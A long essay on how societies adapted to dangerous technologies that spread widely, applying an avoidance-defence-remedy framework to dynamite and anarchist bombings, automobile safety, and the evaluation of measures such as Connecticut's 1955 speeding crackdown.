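# How societies have adapted to dangerous technologies that spread widely

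## What adaptation means and how to tell whether it worked

Societies have repeatedly had to decide how to handle dangerous technologies that they could no longer keep from people. Dynamite, automobiles, firearms, strong cryptography, malware, spam and bots, and cheap drones each reached so many users that authorities either could not control who had them or stopped trying. This kind of spread is usually called diffusion.

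Societies can respond to a dangerous technology in two broad ways, restriction and adaptation. Restriction limits who can make, buy or own the technology. Adaptation takes its spread as given and changes something else, so that the same technology in the same hands does less harm. On the roads, for example, deaths per mile driven fell a long way while the number of cars kept growing. Climate policy makes the same distinction between mitigation (emitting less) and adaptation (building flood defences). The distinction isn't specific to AI, but advanced AI has made it topical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested".

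### From invention to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a technology's invention to the damage it does into five stages. The paper is about AI, but the stages also fit other technologies, such as dynamite. First, someone develops the technology. It then diffuses, meaning that it becomes available to various users. One of them uses it in a way that could cause harm, either on purpose (misuse) or with a worrying chance of an accident. This leads to an initial harm, such as a successful break-in or a fire. The final stage is the impact, which might be deaths, financial losses or damage to national security.

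While restriction targets a technology's development and spread, adaptation targets the later steps in the chain. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defence makes attempts at it fail, and remedy limits the damage when an attempt succeeds.

Cigarette lighters are an everyday example. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission voted for a lighter safety standard in the early 1990s, children under five playing with lighters were causing more than 5,000 house fires a year, with about 150 deaths and more than 1,000 injuries. Even many homes where nobody smoked had lighters, and removing them all was hardly realistic. A parent who puts the lighter on a high shelf is practising avoidance. If the child gets hold of it anyway and strikes it, flame-retardant pyjamas are a defence, since they may not catch fire. If they do, a smoke alarm that wakes the household is a remedy, as are the fire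 brigade, the burns ward and the insurance policy. A medical review, *Prevention of unintentional injuries in children under five years*, lists smoke alarms, flame-retardant sleepwear, sprinklers and child-resistant lighters among the measures with proven or promising evidence.

The borders between the three are partly a matter of choice. Someone who counts the child's injury, rather than the burning curtain, as the initial harm will call the smoke alarm a defence. Bernardi and colleagues accept this for accidents, and advise choosing one use, harm or impact first and then defining the other steps in relation to it.

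The paper's own running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends fraudulent messages to particular employees to get into a company's systems. For avoidance, the company can make its staff's names and contact details hard to find. For defence, it can train staff to recognise such messages and let very few people open the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files mislead whoever buys them. Punishment counts as avoidance, even though it happens after the crime, because the threat of it can deter people from committing one.

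Avoidance can also mean denying people something that the harmful act requires. Denial works best at a choke point, a stage that few firms or suppliers control and that most misuse has to pass through. Keeping lighters on a high shelf depends on a parent remembering to do it every day, whereas the CPSC's standard reached homes by regulating the companies that made and imported lighters.

### Measures that are a bit of both

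Few policies are purely restriction or purely adaptation. Driver licensing stops some people from driving but leaves cars as common as before. A register of buyers lets most customers buy the product, but it blocks a few and gives the police names to follow up.

The child-resistant lighter is also a mixture. *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard* (Smith, Greene and Singh, 2002) describes a standard that requires disposable lighters to resist operation by children younger than five. The standard acts near the start of the chain because it changes the product, and it also shuts out one group of users. It need not reduce the number of lighters in circulation.

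Restriction tends to play a smaller part in managing a technology's risks as the technology spreads. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for this in the case of AI, and these reasons apply to other technologies to varying degrees. First, the number of makers grows until oversight would have to extend to small firms and eventually private citizens. Second, safeguards fail or people remove them. Third, restriction blocks good uses along with bad ones, even where it is feasible.

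Some adaptation happens by itself, as when pedestrians learn to be careful, but some takes deliberate action. Bernardi and colleagues attribute part of the fall in British pedestrian deaths to speed limits and safety campaigns. They also point out that measures against smoking came decades after people widely understood the danger.

### Telling whether a measure worked

In December 1955 the governor of Connecticut, Abraham Ribicoff, announced that drivers convicted of speeding would lose their licence for thirty days on a first conviction, sixty on a second and indefinitely on a third. It had been a bad year, with 324 road deaths. In 1956 there were 284, and Ribicoff said that saving forty lives made the programme "definitely worthwhile". *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) used the episode to show social scientists how to examine such a claim.

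Judging whether a measure worked requires knowing how much people were using the technology. Traffic deaths, for example, can fall because a safety measure works or because people drive less. An exposure-adjusted rate, which is harm divided by the amount of use, accounts for this. Connecticut officials raised the issue in the late summer of 1956, when the year's deaths had almost caught up with those of 1955. They said drivers had covered 100 million more vehicle miles with no increase in deaths.

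Over long periods, the death rate and the total number of deaths can move in opposite directions. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* reports that American deaths rose from 4,200 in 1913 to 44,762 in 2023, while deaths per 100 million miles fell from 18.65 in 1923 to 1.38 in 2023. The rate measures how risky a given journey is, but a country may reasonably care more about how many people die.

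The Boston University professor Itai Vardi, whose history of the subject is the basis of Streetsblog's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter-of-Fact* (2015), found that car industry publications preferred deaths per mile because it let them emphasise safety improvements and play down the danger of letting driving become widespread. So each case needs both numbers, and the denominator should be treated with some suspicion because it is often an estimate. Earlier versions of the Connecticut study estimated mileage from petrol sales. Drivers who slowed down and burned less fuel would then appear to have driven less, which would make the crackdown look less effective than it was.

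A harder problem for Ribicoff was that 1955 had been the worst year of the decade so far. Governments tend to act after bad years, and a more ordinary year tends to follow a bad one whether or not they act, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Campbell and Ross found that the fall in 1956 was less than half the size of the rise the year before.

They then compared Connecticut with four nearby states: New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Deaths per head fell in all four in 1956, and fell further in Rhode Island than in Connecticut. The comparison may understate the policy's effect, because drivers who cross into Connecticut may also slow down at home, which would reduce deaths in the neighbouring states too.

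The improvement lasted long enough to give some support to the view that the crackdown worked. Connecticut's death rate kept falling through 1959 and the gap between it and the neighbouring states widened, while Rhode Island's rate went back up. Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for four better years, though it could easily explain one. Even so, the most powerful statistical analysis available put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at between 5 and 7 per cent, and Campbell and Ross concluded that there was no unequivocal proof. I think their evidence is too weak to support Ribicoff's figure of forty lives saved a year, but a smaller effect is plausible.

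The crackdown also had drawbacks. Licence suspensions for speeding rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956. Many people in the state could hardly live without a car, and some drove despite being suspended. Convictions for driving on a suspended licence, almost unknown before, came to account for some 4 to 6 per cent of all suspensions. Courts also acquitted a larger share of drivers. An assessment of an adaptation should count this kind of harm to liberty and daily life as well as the money spent. A Cato Institute article on airline security after a 1996 airliner crash called for the same, and observed that only a ban on air travel would remove the threat of terrorism entirely.

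The evidence for the lighter standard is somewhat stronger on these questions. According to the CPSC, deaths in fires that children started with lighters fell from 230 in 1994, the year the standard took effect, to 130 in 1998. Among children under five, they fell from 170 to 40, which implies that deaths among older children rose from 60 to 90. The standard did not target older children, so they can serve as a comparison group, and a general improvement in fire safety should have helped them too. The numbers are small, and they cover only lighters, so they would not reflect a shift to playing with matches.

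### When wrongdoers respond

Displacement occurs when wrongdoers switch to another tool, place or target after a measure blocks the first. A terrorist who cannot get a gun onto an aeroplane has a strong reason to look for something else, while a toddler who cannot work a lighter may or may not go looking for matches.

Airport screening is the standard example. American airports introduced metal detectors and passenger searches in the early 1970s, after a wave of hijackings. A review that pooled five studies of such measures found that hijackings fell by about 6 per unit of time, while other attacks, such as bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking, rose by about 6.8. It found no significant effect on all attacks together, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to research on crime programmes. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used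 quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings and assassinations. Fortifying embassies similarly led to fewer sieges but more assassinations in the long run.

Displacement does not happen everywhere. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found signs of displacement in about a quarter of their checks, and about as often they found the reverse, with crime also falling in places the measure had not covered. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cautions that many of these evaluations were too weak for confident conclusions, and that most did not allow displaced crime to be compared with prevented crime. Few evaluations concentrate on side effects, according to CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*,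 so a lack of reported displacement may mean that nobody looked for it.

How well defenders can keep up depends in part on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack with a technology and to protect against that attack. The idea comes from military studies, and writers use it loosely. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) uses it to mean the relative ease of attacking and defending, while *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) uses it to mean how much one side must invest, relative to the other, to win. The latter also points out that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other meanings, including the extent of the damage and the incentive to attack at all. It concludes that finding ways to shift the balance towards defence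 is probably more useful than working out which side it favours. That seems right for the historical cases too, since the balance shifted in most of them.

### The choice of cases

The seven technologies are useful to compare because each spread widely and did serious harm, and because people tried many different things in response. The chemicals used to make explosives and drugs belong beside them as a test of choke points, because they have lawful uses everywhere but still pass through suppliers.

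The technologies differ in how they cause harm. Cars kill mostly by accident, while malware does damage deliberately. Firearms are involved in murders, suicides and accidents. Cryptography injures nobody directly but can hide people who do. Criminals may respond to a countermeasure by moving elsewhere, which road hazards don't do, so displacement and duration matter most where harm is intended. The evidence is also thinnest there. A review of counter-terrorism measures published by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations, and some signs that certain measures may increase terrorism.

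They also differ in whether the technology is an object or software. Objects come out of factories and cross borders, and each one costs money to make. Software and repairs to it can be copied for almost nothing. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* summarises the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, since flaws in it are hard to keep secret and programmers can fix the ones they learn about. By contrast, an army gains little by publishing where its landmines are. Drones are in between because they are hardware that runs on software.

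Societies survived all of these technologies, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Connecticut could try something, count the deaths and try again, but Bernardi and colleagues warn that some risks may be path-dependent, threatening irreversible damage if they go unchecked even for a while. A technology that destroyed the society it spread through would leave no history of successful adaptation to study, so the surviving cases are likely to make adaptation look more dependable than it is. The set is also biased against restriction, because it deliberately excludes technologies that governments did manage to keep from most people, above all nuclear weapons. The failed or abandoned restrictions within it are therefore weak evidence of how often restriction fails in general.

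## Dynamite and the anarchist bombings, 1867 to the 1930s

Dynamite began as a tool for breaking rock. Miners had used gunpowder since the seventeenth century, and in the 1860s the Swedish engineer Alfred Nobel started selling a much stronger substitute, nitroglycerine, as "blasting oil". According to the magazine Invention & Technology, orders came in from all over the world, and American railway builders urgently needed a way to get through hard rock. But nitroglycerine sometimes exploded before it reached the customer. A salesman's sample blew up outside a hotel in Greenwich Village, New York, injuring 18 people and leaving a four-foot crater in the pavement.

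In 1867 Nobel patented dynamite, a more stable form of nitroglycerine. People could now carry, store and sell a powerful explosive with far less risk. As an article in Overland points out, this helped miners, builders and railway tunnel crews, and it also gave revolutionaries a cheap, portable weapon.

In *Power to the People*, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin traced how dynamite, and later the Kalashnikov rifle, reached violent groups. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), which reviews the book, reports that governments were reluctant to restrict dynamite, even after a run of accidents and attacks, because demand from railways and mines was so strong. Nobel tried to keep control through patents and his own factories around the world, but competitors soon sold as many as 125 varieties. Armies might have claimed the invention for themselves, but they found it too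 violent and unstable for firing shells.

Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, describes the spread of dynamite as open innovation. In a closed period, governments pay for important weapons and keep them secret, as they did with nuclear bombs. In an open period, the public can buy new technologies, experiment with them and find uses the inventor never planned. In the late nineteenth century, people could buy explosives at hardware stores or by post, and dynamite sold in Oregon for 36 cents a pound. Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers in Law and colleagues, objects that nearly all the features that make a technology attractive to terrorists, such as low cost and ease of use, also make it useful to everyone else. Cronin's theory is therefore more useful for identifying technologies that are likely to reach violent groups than for deciding how to regulate them.

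### Accidents and the Explosives Act 1875

Britain acted to prevent accidental explosions before it acted against bombers. The *Explosives Act, 1875*, passed that June (text in the Irish Statute Book), allowed gunpowder to be made for sale or practical use only in factories that were licensed or already lawful. Traders could keep it only in those factories, in approved magazines and stores, or on registered premises. The Act's definition of explosives included dynamite and nitroglycerine, for which the government could set separate conditions.

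To open a new factory, an owner had to send the Home Secretary a plan drawn to scale. The draft licence covered the distances between buildings, the amount of explosive allowed in each and the maximum number of people who could work there. The local authority then held a hearing at which neighbours could object. If it refused, the owner could appeal to the Home Secretary, whose decision was final.

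The rules for daily work were equally detailed. Owners had to cover exposed iron and steel inside the dangerous buildings, fit lightning conductors where required, and keep matches out with measures such as searches and work clothes without pockets. Nobody under sixteen could enter a dangerous building without adult supervision. Some of these rules made an explosion less likely, while the spacing of buildings and the limits on staff reduced how many people one could kill.

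Government inspectors could enter factories, magazines and stores at any hour, ask questions about safety and take samples. The Act barred anyone with a business interest in explosives from serving as an inspector. If an inspector found something unnecessarily dangerous that no rule covered, he could order the owner to fix it. The owner could dispute the order through arbitration, but faced a penalty of up to £20 a day for ignoring it.

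The Act also required owners to notify the government of any fire or explosion at a factory, magazine or store, even if it hurt nobody. If an accident destroyed a magazine or store, the owner needed permission to rebuild it. The inspectors reported on their work each year, and the government presented the report to both houses of Parliament.

These reports let officials learn from accidents. Because explosives production was growing, a fair test of the Act would compare deaths per worker, or per ton produced, before and after 1875. The licensing system is good reason to expect that the Act saved lives, but it does not measure how many.

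The Act did much less to prevent deliberate harm. Private individuals could keep up to thirty pounds of gunpowder at home without a licence, as long as they did not sell it. Licensing made theft and secret manufacture somewhat harder, but its main purpose was to prevent accidental explosions.

### The bombers

The Fenians, Irish nationalists with a base in the United States, brought dynamite to British cities in the 1880s. *The Terrorist Cell* (Osborne, 2013) covers five organised campaigns between 1881 and 1896, though the last two got no further than attempts. The bombers attacked London railway stations in February 1884, and that year a bomb damaged the offices of the police unit hunting them and destroyed some of its records on the Fenians. In January 1885, explosions at Westminster and the Tower of London caused an international sensation but few injuries.

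The anarchists who followed had a different aim and a looser organisation. Some believed in "propaganda by the deed", the idea that a spectacular act of violence could inspire people to revolt. In the 1890s a man known as Ravachol set off bombs in Paris. His imitators attacked the Chamber of Deputies and Parisian cafés, according to the chapter *No one is safe*. In 1894 an anarchist assassinated the French president, Sadi Carnot. In Barcelona in June 1896, a bomb at the rear of a Corpus Christi procession killed twelve people and injured more than sixty. Civil and military leaders were marching at the front, but the victims were ordinary people, including children.

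In the United States the worst attacks came later. At the end of April 1919 anarchists mailed thirty bombs to officials and other prominent people, and on 2 June explosions hit officials' homes in seven cities almost simultaneously. On 16 September 1920 a large dynamite bomb packed with iron slugs exploded on Wall Street. *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Jensen, 2009) gives the toll as 33 dead and more than 200 injured, though other accounts put the deaths at 30 or 38.

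The historian Richard Bach Jensen calculates that anarchists killed at least 160 people and injured about 500 outside Russia between 1880 and 1914. That total includes attacks with guns and daggers as well as bombs, so the toll from dynamite was smaller. The toll in Russia was far higher. Jensen cites figures from the historian Anna Geifman, who estimated that terrorists of all kinds killed or wounded 17,000 people there between 1901 and 1916, and that anarchists were responsible for most of these casualties. There were 4,000 political killings in 1906 and 1907 alone, and anarchists may have committed half of them.

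Differences in counting methods cannot explain so large a gap. Russia after the revolution of 1905 was close to civil war, and central authority had temporarily collapsed. Dynamite was available in peaceful countries too, so political conditions must explain much of the gap. Cronin's claim that the anarchist wave killed or injured thousands of civilians holds only if it includes Russia or defines anarchists broadly. Newspapers of the time tended to call anyone who threw a bomb an anarchist.

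### Laws, police and guards

Several governments responded to the bombings of the early 1880s with laws against the criminal use of explosives. Britain's law, passed in April 1883, made it a crime to possess explosives in suspicious circumstances. Germany followed in 1884, Austria in 1885, Belgium in 1886 and Switzerland in 1894. These laws gave police grounds to arrest a bomber before an attack, but left dynamite on sale to miners and builders.

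London's Metropolitan Police set up its Special Branch in 1883 to work against the Fenians. Osborne attributes the end of organised Irish bombing by 1896 mainly to the popularity of Home Rule, a proposal for Irish self-government, and to British spies who had reached the leadership of the Clan na Gael, an Irish-American revolutionary organisation. The explosives inspectorate, which Parliament had created to prevent factory accidents, also helped by identifying links between bombings.

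The Special Branch then turned to the anarchists. Jensen credits it with preventing several bombings in the 1890s, and no anarchist attacked a monarch or statesman on British soil. Policing may not fully explain this record, because Britain also had popular institutions and, by 1900, the world's largest organised labour movement. It also gave refuge to anarchists from abroad, who may have had their own reasons not to antagonise their hosts. Britain and France both built facilities in the 1890s to dispose of bombs that police had recovered.

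Bodyguards became professional around the same time. After an anarchist killed King Umberto of Italy in 1900 and another shot President William McKinley in 1901, Italy created a special unit to protect the king, and the US Secret Service took over the full-time protection of the president. In March 1912 a young bricklayer, Antonio D'Alba, fired at Umberto's son, King Victor Emmanuel III, in Rome and missed. A guard on a bicycle overpowered him before he could fire at the king again. Jensen (2013), in *The Pre-1914 Anarchist "Lone Wolf" Terrorist and Governmental Responses*, attributes the king's survival partly to the new security arrangements and partly to luck.

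Only a few people had guards, so an attacker could choose an easier target. A bomb thrown at a well-protected king could also kill people in the crowd around him. Serious attempts on King Alfonso of Spain in 1905, 1906 and 1913 left scores of people dead, but the king survived them all. Explosives laws could not stop assassins from using daggers and pistols, which were better suited to assassination than bombs.

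### Cooperation between governments

An Italian anarchist murdered Empress Elisabeth of Austria in Switzerland in September 1898. Two months later, diplomats and police officials from across Europe met in Rome for the first international conference against terrorism. The French ambassador thought its final agreement was worthless. But police officials also agreed in two secret meetings to exchange more information, which Jensen considers one of the conference's most important results.

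The conference also promoted *portrait parlé*, a system for describing a face precisely enough that a policeman elsewhere could recognise a suspect. At the time, few countries required passports, and most police forces had not yet adopted fingerprinting. The conference recommended that governments stop treating the assassins of heads of state as political offenders, whom extradition treaties usually protected. Sir Howard Vincent, a British delegate, asserted that the conference had prevented anarchist outrages for a year and a half, but he was not a neutral judge because he had started the secret meetings of police.

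In March 1904 ten countries signed the St Petersburg Protocol, another secret agreement. It set procedures for expelling anarchists, called for a central office in each country and let police forces communicate directly. Spain and Portugal joined a few months later, but Britain, France, Italy and the United States stayed out. Italy worried that other countries would send thousands of its anarchists home. The United States had no national police force to take part, and it preferred to keep foreign anarchists out through a 1903 immigration law, according to the abstract of *The Global War on Anarchism*. Under that law the United States excluded or expelled only about fifty people until 1919. The law could not have stopped McKinley's assassin, Leon Czolgosz, who was born in Detroit.

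Jensen knows of no specific attack that either agreement prevented. He sees the agreements as part of a wider improvement in police intelligence, which is plausible but hard to test. The clearest evidence comes from Italy, which built its own network of officers and informers abroad after 1900. In 1911 Italian police arrested three anarchists who apparently planned to attack the king in Turin. Two of them had come from New York with weapons and explosives. Italian consuls in New York and Geneva had helped, and no new treaty was necessary.

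### What the response cost

From the 1890s on, at least thirteen countries passed laws aimed specifically at anarchist violence. Many went well beyond explosives and punished incitement, public support for anarchist crimes and membership of anarchist associations. France's laws of December 1893 and July 1894, which critics called the *lois scélérates* ("villainous laws"), also restricted what newspapers could publish about anarchist trials. Otto von Bismarck in Germany and Francesco Crispi in Italy used the fear of anarchists to pass laws that their governments later turned against socialist parties, although the socialists did not support terrorism.

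Spain responded most harshly. After the Corpus Christi bombing, the government declared martial law in Barcelona and arrested more than 400 people, many of whom were not anarchists. Guards at the Montjuich fortress beat prisoners, burned them with hot irons and tore out their nails to extract confessions. A military court sentenced five anarchists to death in a secret trial, though Jensen thinks that almost certainly none of them had planted the bomb. Many historians now suspect a Frenchman who escaped to Argentina. In August 1897 Michele Angiolillo, an Italian anarchist who had seen the torture marks on a released prisoner, assassinated the Spanish prime minister in revenge.

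Police agents sometimes caused the violence they were supposed to prevent. In 1902 a dismissed informer used money from an Italian police officer in London to buy a revolver, travelled to Brussels and fired three shots at King Leopold of Belgium. In 1903 a captain of the Spanish civil guard organised a bomb plot to impress his superiors by foiling it. In Barcelona the police informer Joan Rull planted bombs that he was then supposed to help find. In 1911 a double agent fatally shot the Russian prime minister, Pyotr Stolypin, at a theatre, which he had entered with a ticket from the police.

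### Why the bombings declined

According to Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, Cronin argues that regulation reduced dynamite bombings in Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. She argues that the United States failed to regulate dynamite, and that bombings continued there until the country dealt with their social causes. Even on her account, then, American bombings could decline without lasting control of dynamite.

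The evidence for Cronin's view includes a database of 1,291 reported bombings. According to Hammes, most of them took place within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives, which fits the idea that easy access encouraged attacks. However, manufacturers built their factories to serve mines, railways and growing industrial regions, which also had large cities and bitter labour disputes. The finding would be more persuasive if the bombings were closer to factories than the general population was.

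Hammes also reports 216 bombings by anarchists and trade unionists in the United States between 1867 and 1934, about a sixth of the worldwide total if that total covers the same years. A comparison with Europe would need to account for population, the amount of dynamite in use and the bombers' motives. According to the Star Tribune, the New York Times wrote in 1908 that anarchists and others set off an average of one bomb a month in New York. The Iron Workers Union used dynamite to force employers to negotiate, and European laws against anarchists offer little evidence about how to end that kind of labour conflict in America.

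The United States tried national licensing once in this period, under the Federal Explosives Act of October 1917, which required licences to make, sell or possess explosives. The act was a wartime measure and did not become permanent. Lasting federal controls on commercial explosives came only in 1970, which gave bombers more reason to make their own.

The timing of explosives laws gives Cronin's argument some support. Britain and Germany had such laws before the 1890s and escaped the worst of that decade's bombings, while France, Spain and Italy legislated later and suffered more. Belgium doesn't fit this pattern well, since it passed its law in 1886 and still had anarchist bombings in the 1890s. Spain is a bigger problem for the argument because it passed special laws in 1894 and 1896, yet its bombings resumed in 1903 after a pause.

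Jensen gives more weight to politics and mainly compares Italy and Spain. Both countries had violent anarchists, and both used harsh repression in the 1890s. Italy changed course after 1900 under Giovanni Giolitti, who was interior minister and then prime minister. He tolerated unions and strikes, which gave angry workers another way to fight for change. He refused to pass new laws against anarchists and tried to keep them out of the news. After D'Alba shot at the king, Giolitti told parliament about D'Alba's criminal record but not his anarchism. An ordinary court sentenced D'Alba to thirty years in prison, and nobody tried to avenge him.

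Though lenient in other ways, Giolitti enlarged the police and their network of informers, and in June 1906 the police found bombs near a railway line on which the king was about to travel. But when a bomb at a seminary in Livorno killed a twelve-year-old boy in 1902, the police released suspects who had alibis and, as far as Jensen knows, tortured nobody. They never conclusively identified the bomber. Spain continued to use military courts and suppress strikes. In 1909 it executed the anarchist educator Francisco Ferrer after an uprising in Barcelona, and he became famous across Europe as a martyr. An anarchist killed another Spanish prime minister in 1912.

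The comparison between Italy and Spain is better evidence than a list of laws because the two countries started from fairly similar positions and then diverged. It cannot show which of Giolitti's policies mattered, though, because he allowed legal unions, improved intelligence and reduced publicity at the same time. Italy's economy was also developing faster than Spain's, which may explain some of the difference. Police provocateurs helped create some of the plots that Italian police foiled, so counting foiled plots would exaggerate the police's success.

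Jensen's claim that heavy repression only made matters worse is too strong. Angiolillo's revenge killing supports it, but Spain then had more than five years without anarchist terrorism, which Jensen attributes partly to police repression, along with economic recovery, pro-labour laws and shorter sentences for the surviving prisoners. In France, calm followed both the harsh law of July 1894 and the growth of anarchist trade unionism from 1895, so the timing does not show which did more. Repression probably backfired when it was brutal, public and aimed at innocent people, as in Barcelona, though even there it may have suppressed some violence for a while.

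Political reform protected Italy from bombings only for a time. They returned after the First World War, and in March 1921 an explosion at the Diana Theatre in Milan killed 21 people, the year before Benito Mussolini took power. In Barcelona, gunmen working for employers and for anarchists murdered more than 700 people between 1919 and 1923. Dictatorships then crushed the anarchists in Italy and Spain, as the Bolsheviks had in Russia. Jensen also links the decline in bombings to returning prosperity and stability elsewhere, and to the Russian Revolution, which gave radicals a more powerful movement to join and newspapers a new enemy to write about. The Royal Gazette suggests that the creation of the Soviet Union may have done the most to end the bombings.

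This last explanation fits the 1920s better than explosives regulation does, because the attacks faded in countries with very different laws while dynamite stayed in ordinary commercial use. The murder of King Alexander of Yugoslavia in 1934 prompted a League of Nations convention against terrorism. The convention, completed at a conference in 1937, did not mention anarchists.

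## Automobiles, 1900 to today

Cars have killed far more people than the dynamite bombers did, almost always by accident. In 1900 the United States had 8,000 registered vehicles and 36 road deaths. In 1923 it had 15 million vehicles and 17,870 deaths. The yearly counts in the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) add up to about four million deaths.

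Over the same period, the risk per mile driven fell by more than 90 percent. Until the mid-1960s, American officials mostly tried to change how people behaved on the road. From 1966, they also required manufacturers to change the cars.

### Who the streets were for

Before cars, city people treated the street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. Vendors sold goods from pushcarts and children played there. The historian Peter Norton argues in *Street Rivals* (2007) that the car's main advantage, its speed, conflicted with this view of the street. His *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* recounts that in 1914 the chamber of commerce in Rome, New York, still had to ask residents not to manicure their nails on the streetcar tracks.

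Traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before. According to *The Modern Moloch*, a radio documentary by 99% Invisible, about three quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians, and half of those pedestrians were under sixteen.

Newspapers and courts mostly blamed drivers. In 1923 the St. Louis Post-Dispatch wrote that when a driver killed a child who had darted into the road, the "plea of unavoidable accident in such cases is the perjury of a murderer" (quoted in a University of Virginia article on Norton's work). In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a rule in the city of Joliet that made pedestrians use crosswalks or cross at right angles. A New York traffic judge said in 1923 that driving was a privilege that the state could limit or withdraw.

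The obvious remedy was to slow cars down. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles per hour, but police could hardly enforce limits that low. Many people therefore wanted governors, devices that prevent a car from exceeding a set speed. In 1923 about 42,000 residents of Cincinnati signed a petition for a local law requiring governors set at 25 miles per hour. Car dealers campaigned against it, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. But in a 1926 survey of police chiefs, 318 favoured governors and 161 opposed them, and the limits they suggested averaged about 35 miles per hour.

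Proposals like this alarmed car clubs, dealers and manufacturers, who called themselves "motordom". Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned that bad publicity could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions", and wanted to persuade city people that streets were for vehicles. Motordom also popularised "jay walker", an obscure Midwestern insult, for people who crossed the street where they liked, and by 1930 the term was in ordinary use. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted a traffic ordinance that gave cars priority, and it quickly became the model for the country, according to the history site Bunk.

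Norton denies that a democratic majority chose this change or that a free market produced it. He shows convincingly that motordom organised to bring it about, but much of his evidence for public hostility comes from judges, editors and people who wrote to newspapers. The Cincinnati vote suggests that many others were less hostile, even allowing for the dealers' campaign. Americans also kept buying cars, and registrations rose from 15 million in 1923 to almost 27 million in 1930.

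Keeping pedestrians out of the road was a form of avoidance, and it probably saved many lives. But it put most of the burden on pedestrians rather than on the drivers who endangered them.

### Blaming the driver

UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States* follows Norton in calling the period from the 1920s to the 1960s the "control" era. Engineers would design roads for smooth traffic, schools would teach people to drive, and the police would deal with bad drivers. Cities put up traffic signals, and one state after another introduced driving licences and tests.

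Much of this was based on the belief that bad drivers caused crashes. They often did, but teaching them was not necessarily the best way to prevent deaths. When researchers later tested driver education in schools, they found little evidence that it reduced crashes. It also led some teenagers to get their licences earlier, which exposed them to more risk. Graduated licences, which keep new drivers off the road at night or limit their passengers, have a better record of reducing crashes.

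Even so, deaths per 100 million miles fell from 24.08 in 1921 to 5.30 in 1965. The average fall was 3.4 per cent a year, faster than the 2.6 per cent a year from 1965 to 2025. Better roads, brakes and lights, more experienced drivers and fewer people walking in the road must all have helped. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because they all changed together and few people ran careful evaluations at the time.

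But the number of deaths rose from 13,253 to 47,089. Deaths per 100,000 people roughly doubled, from about 12 to 24. The death rate per mile then began to rise too, from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, as baby boomers started driving.

### Haddon's matrix and the laws of 1966

The physician William Haddon studied crashes the way an epidemiologist studies a disease. He divided a crash into three phases (before, during and after) and examined the person, the vehicle and the surroundings in each. The resulting nine-cell table is now known as the Haddon matrix.

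Suppose a man drives home drunk on a country road one night in 1964. He takes a bend too fast, skids and hits a tree. His chest strikes the steering column, and he bleeds to death before he reaches a hospital.

| | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | He is drunk and speeding. A police check might have stopped him. | The car skids. Electronic stability control might have kept it on course. | The bend is dark and unmarked. Signs and rumble strips would have warned him. |
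| During the crash | He is not wearing a belt. | The steering column is rigid. One that collapsed, or an airbag, would have cushioned his chest. | The tree stands beside the road. A guard rail would have kept the car away from it. |
| After the crash | He is bleeding. A passer-by trained in first aid might have slowed it. | Nobody knows he has crashed. A car that called for help would have saved time. | The hospital is far away. A good ambulance crew could have treated him on the way. |

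A 1964 police report would probably have listed drunk driving as the cause of this death. That would have been correct, but drunk driving fills only one of the nine cells in Haddon's matrix, and a measure in any of the other eight might have saved him. If the injury counts as the initial harm, Haddon's three phases correspond closely to avoidance, defence and remedy.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought the case for safer vehicles to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). He accused carmakers of putting style and cost ahead of safety, and argued in the first chapter that the Chevrolet Corvair was prone to going out of control. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Government tests later found that the Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars, but by then Nader's broader argument had changed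 the law.

In September 1966 President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for new vehicles, and the Highway Safety Act, which pushed states to run safety programmes by threatening to withhold road money. William Haddon became the first head of the agency that is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The first federal vehicle standards took effect in 1968.

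Regulating carmakers was an effective way to reach most new cars, since a few companies built nearly all of them. But a standard for new cars takes many years to reach the whole fleet. In 2012, every new car had electronic stability control, but only about a fifth of the cars on the road did. Crash-test ratings gave carmakers a reason to go beyond the legal minimum. The IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, crashed a 1959 Chevrolet Bel Air into a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu and found that the Bel Air's driver would have died.

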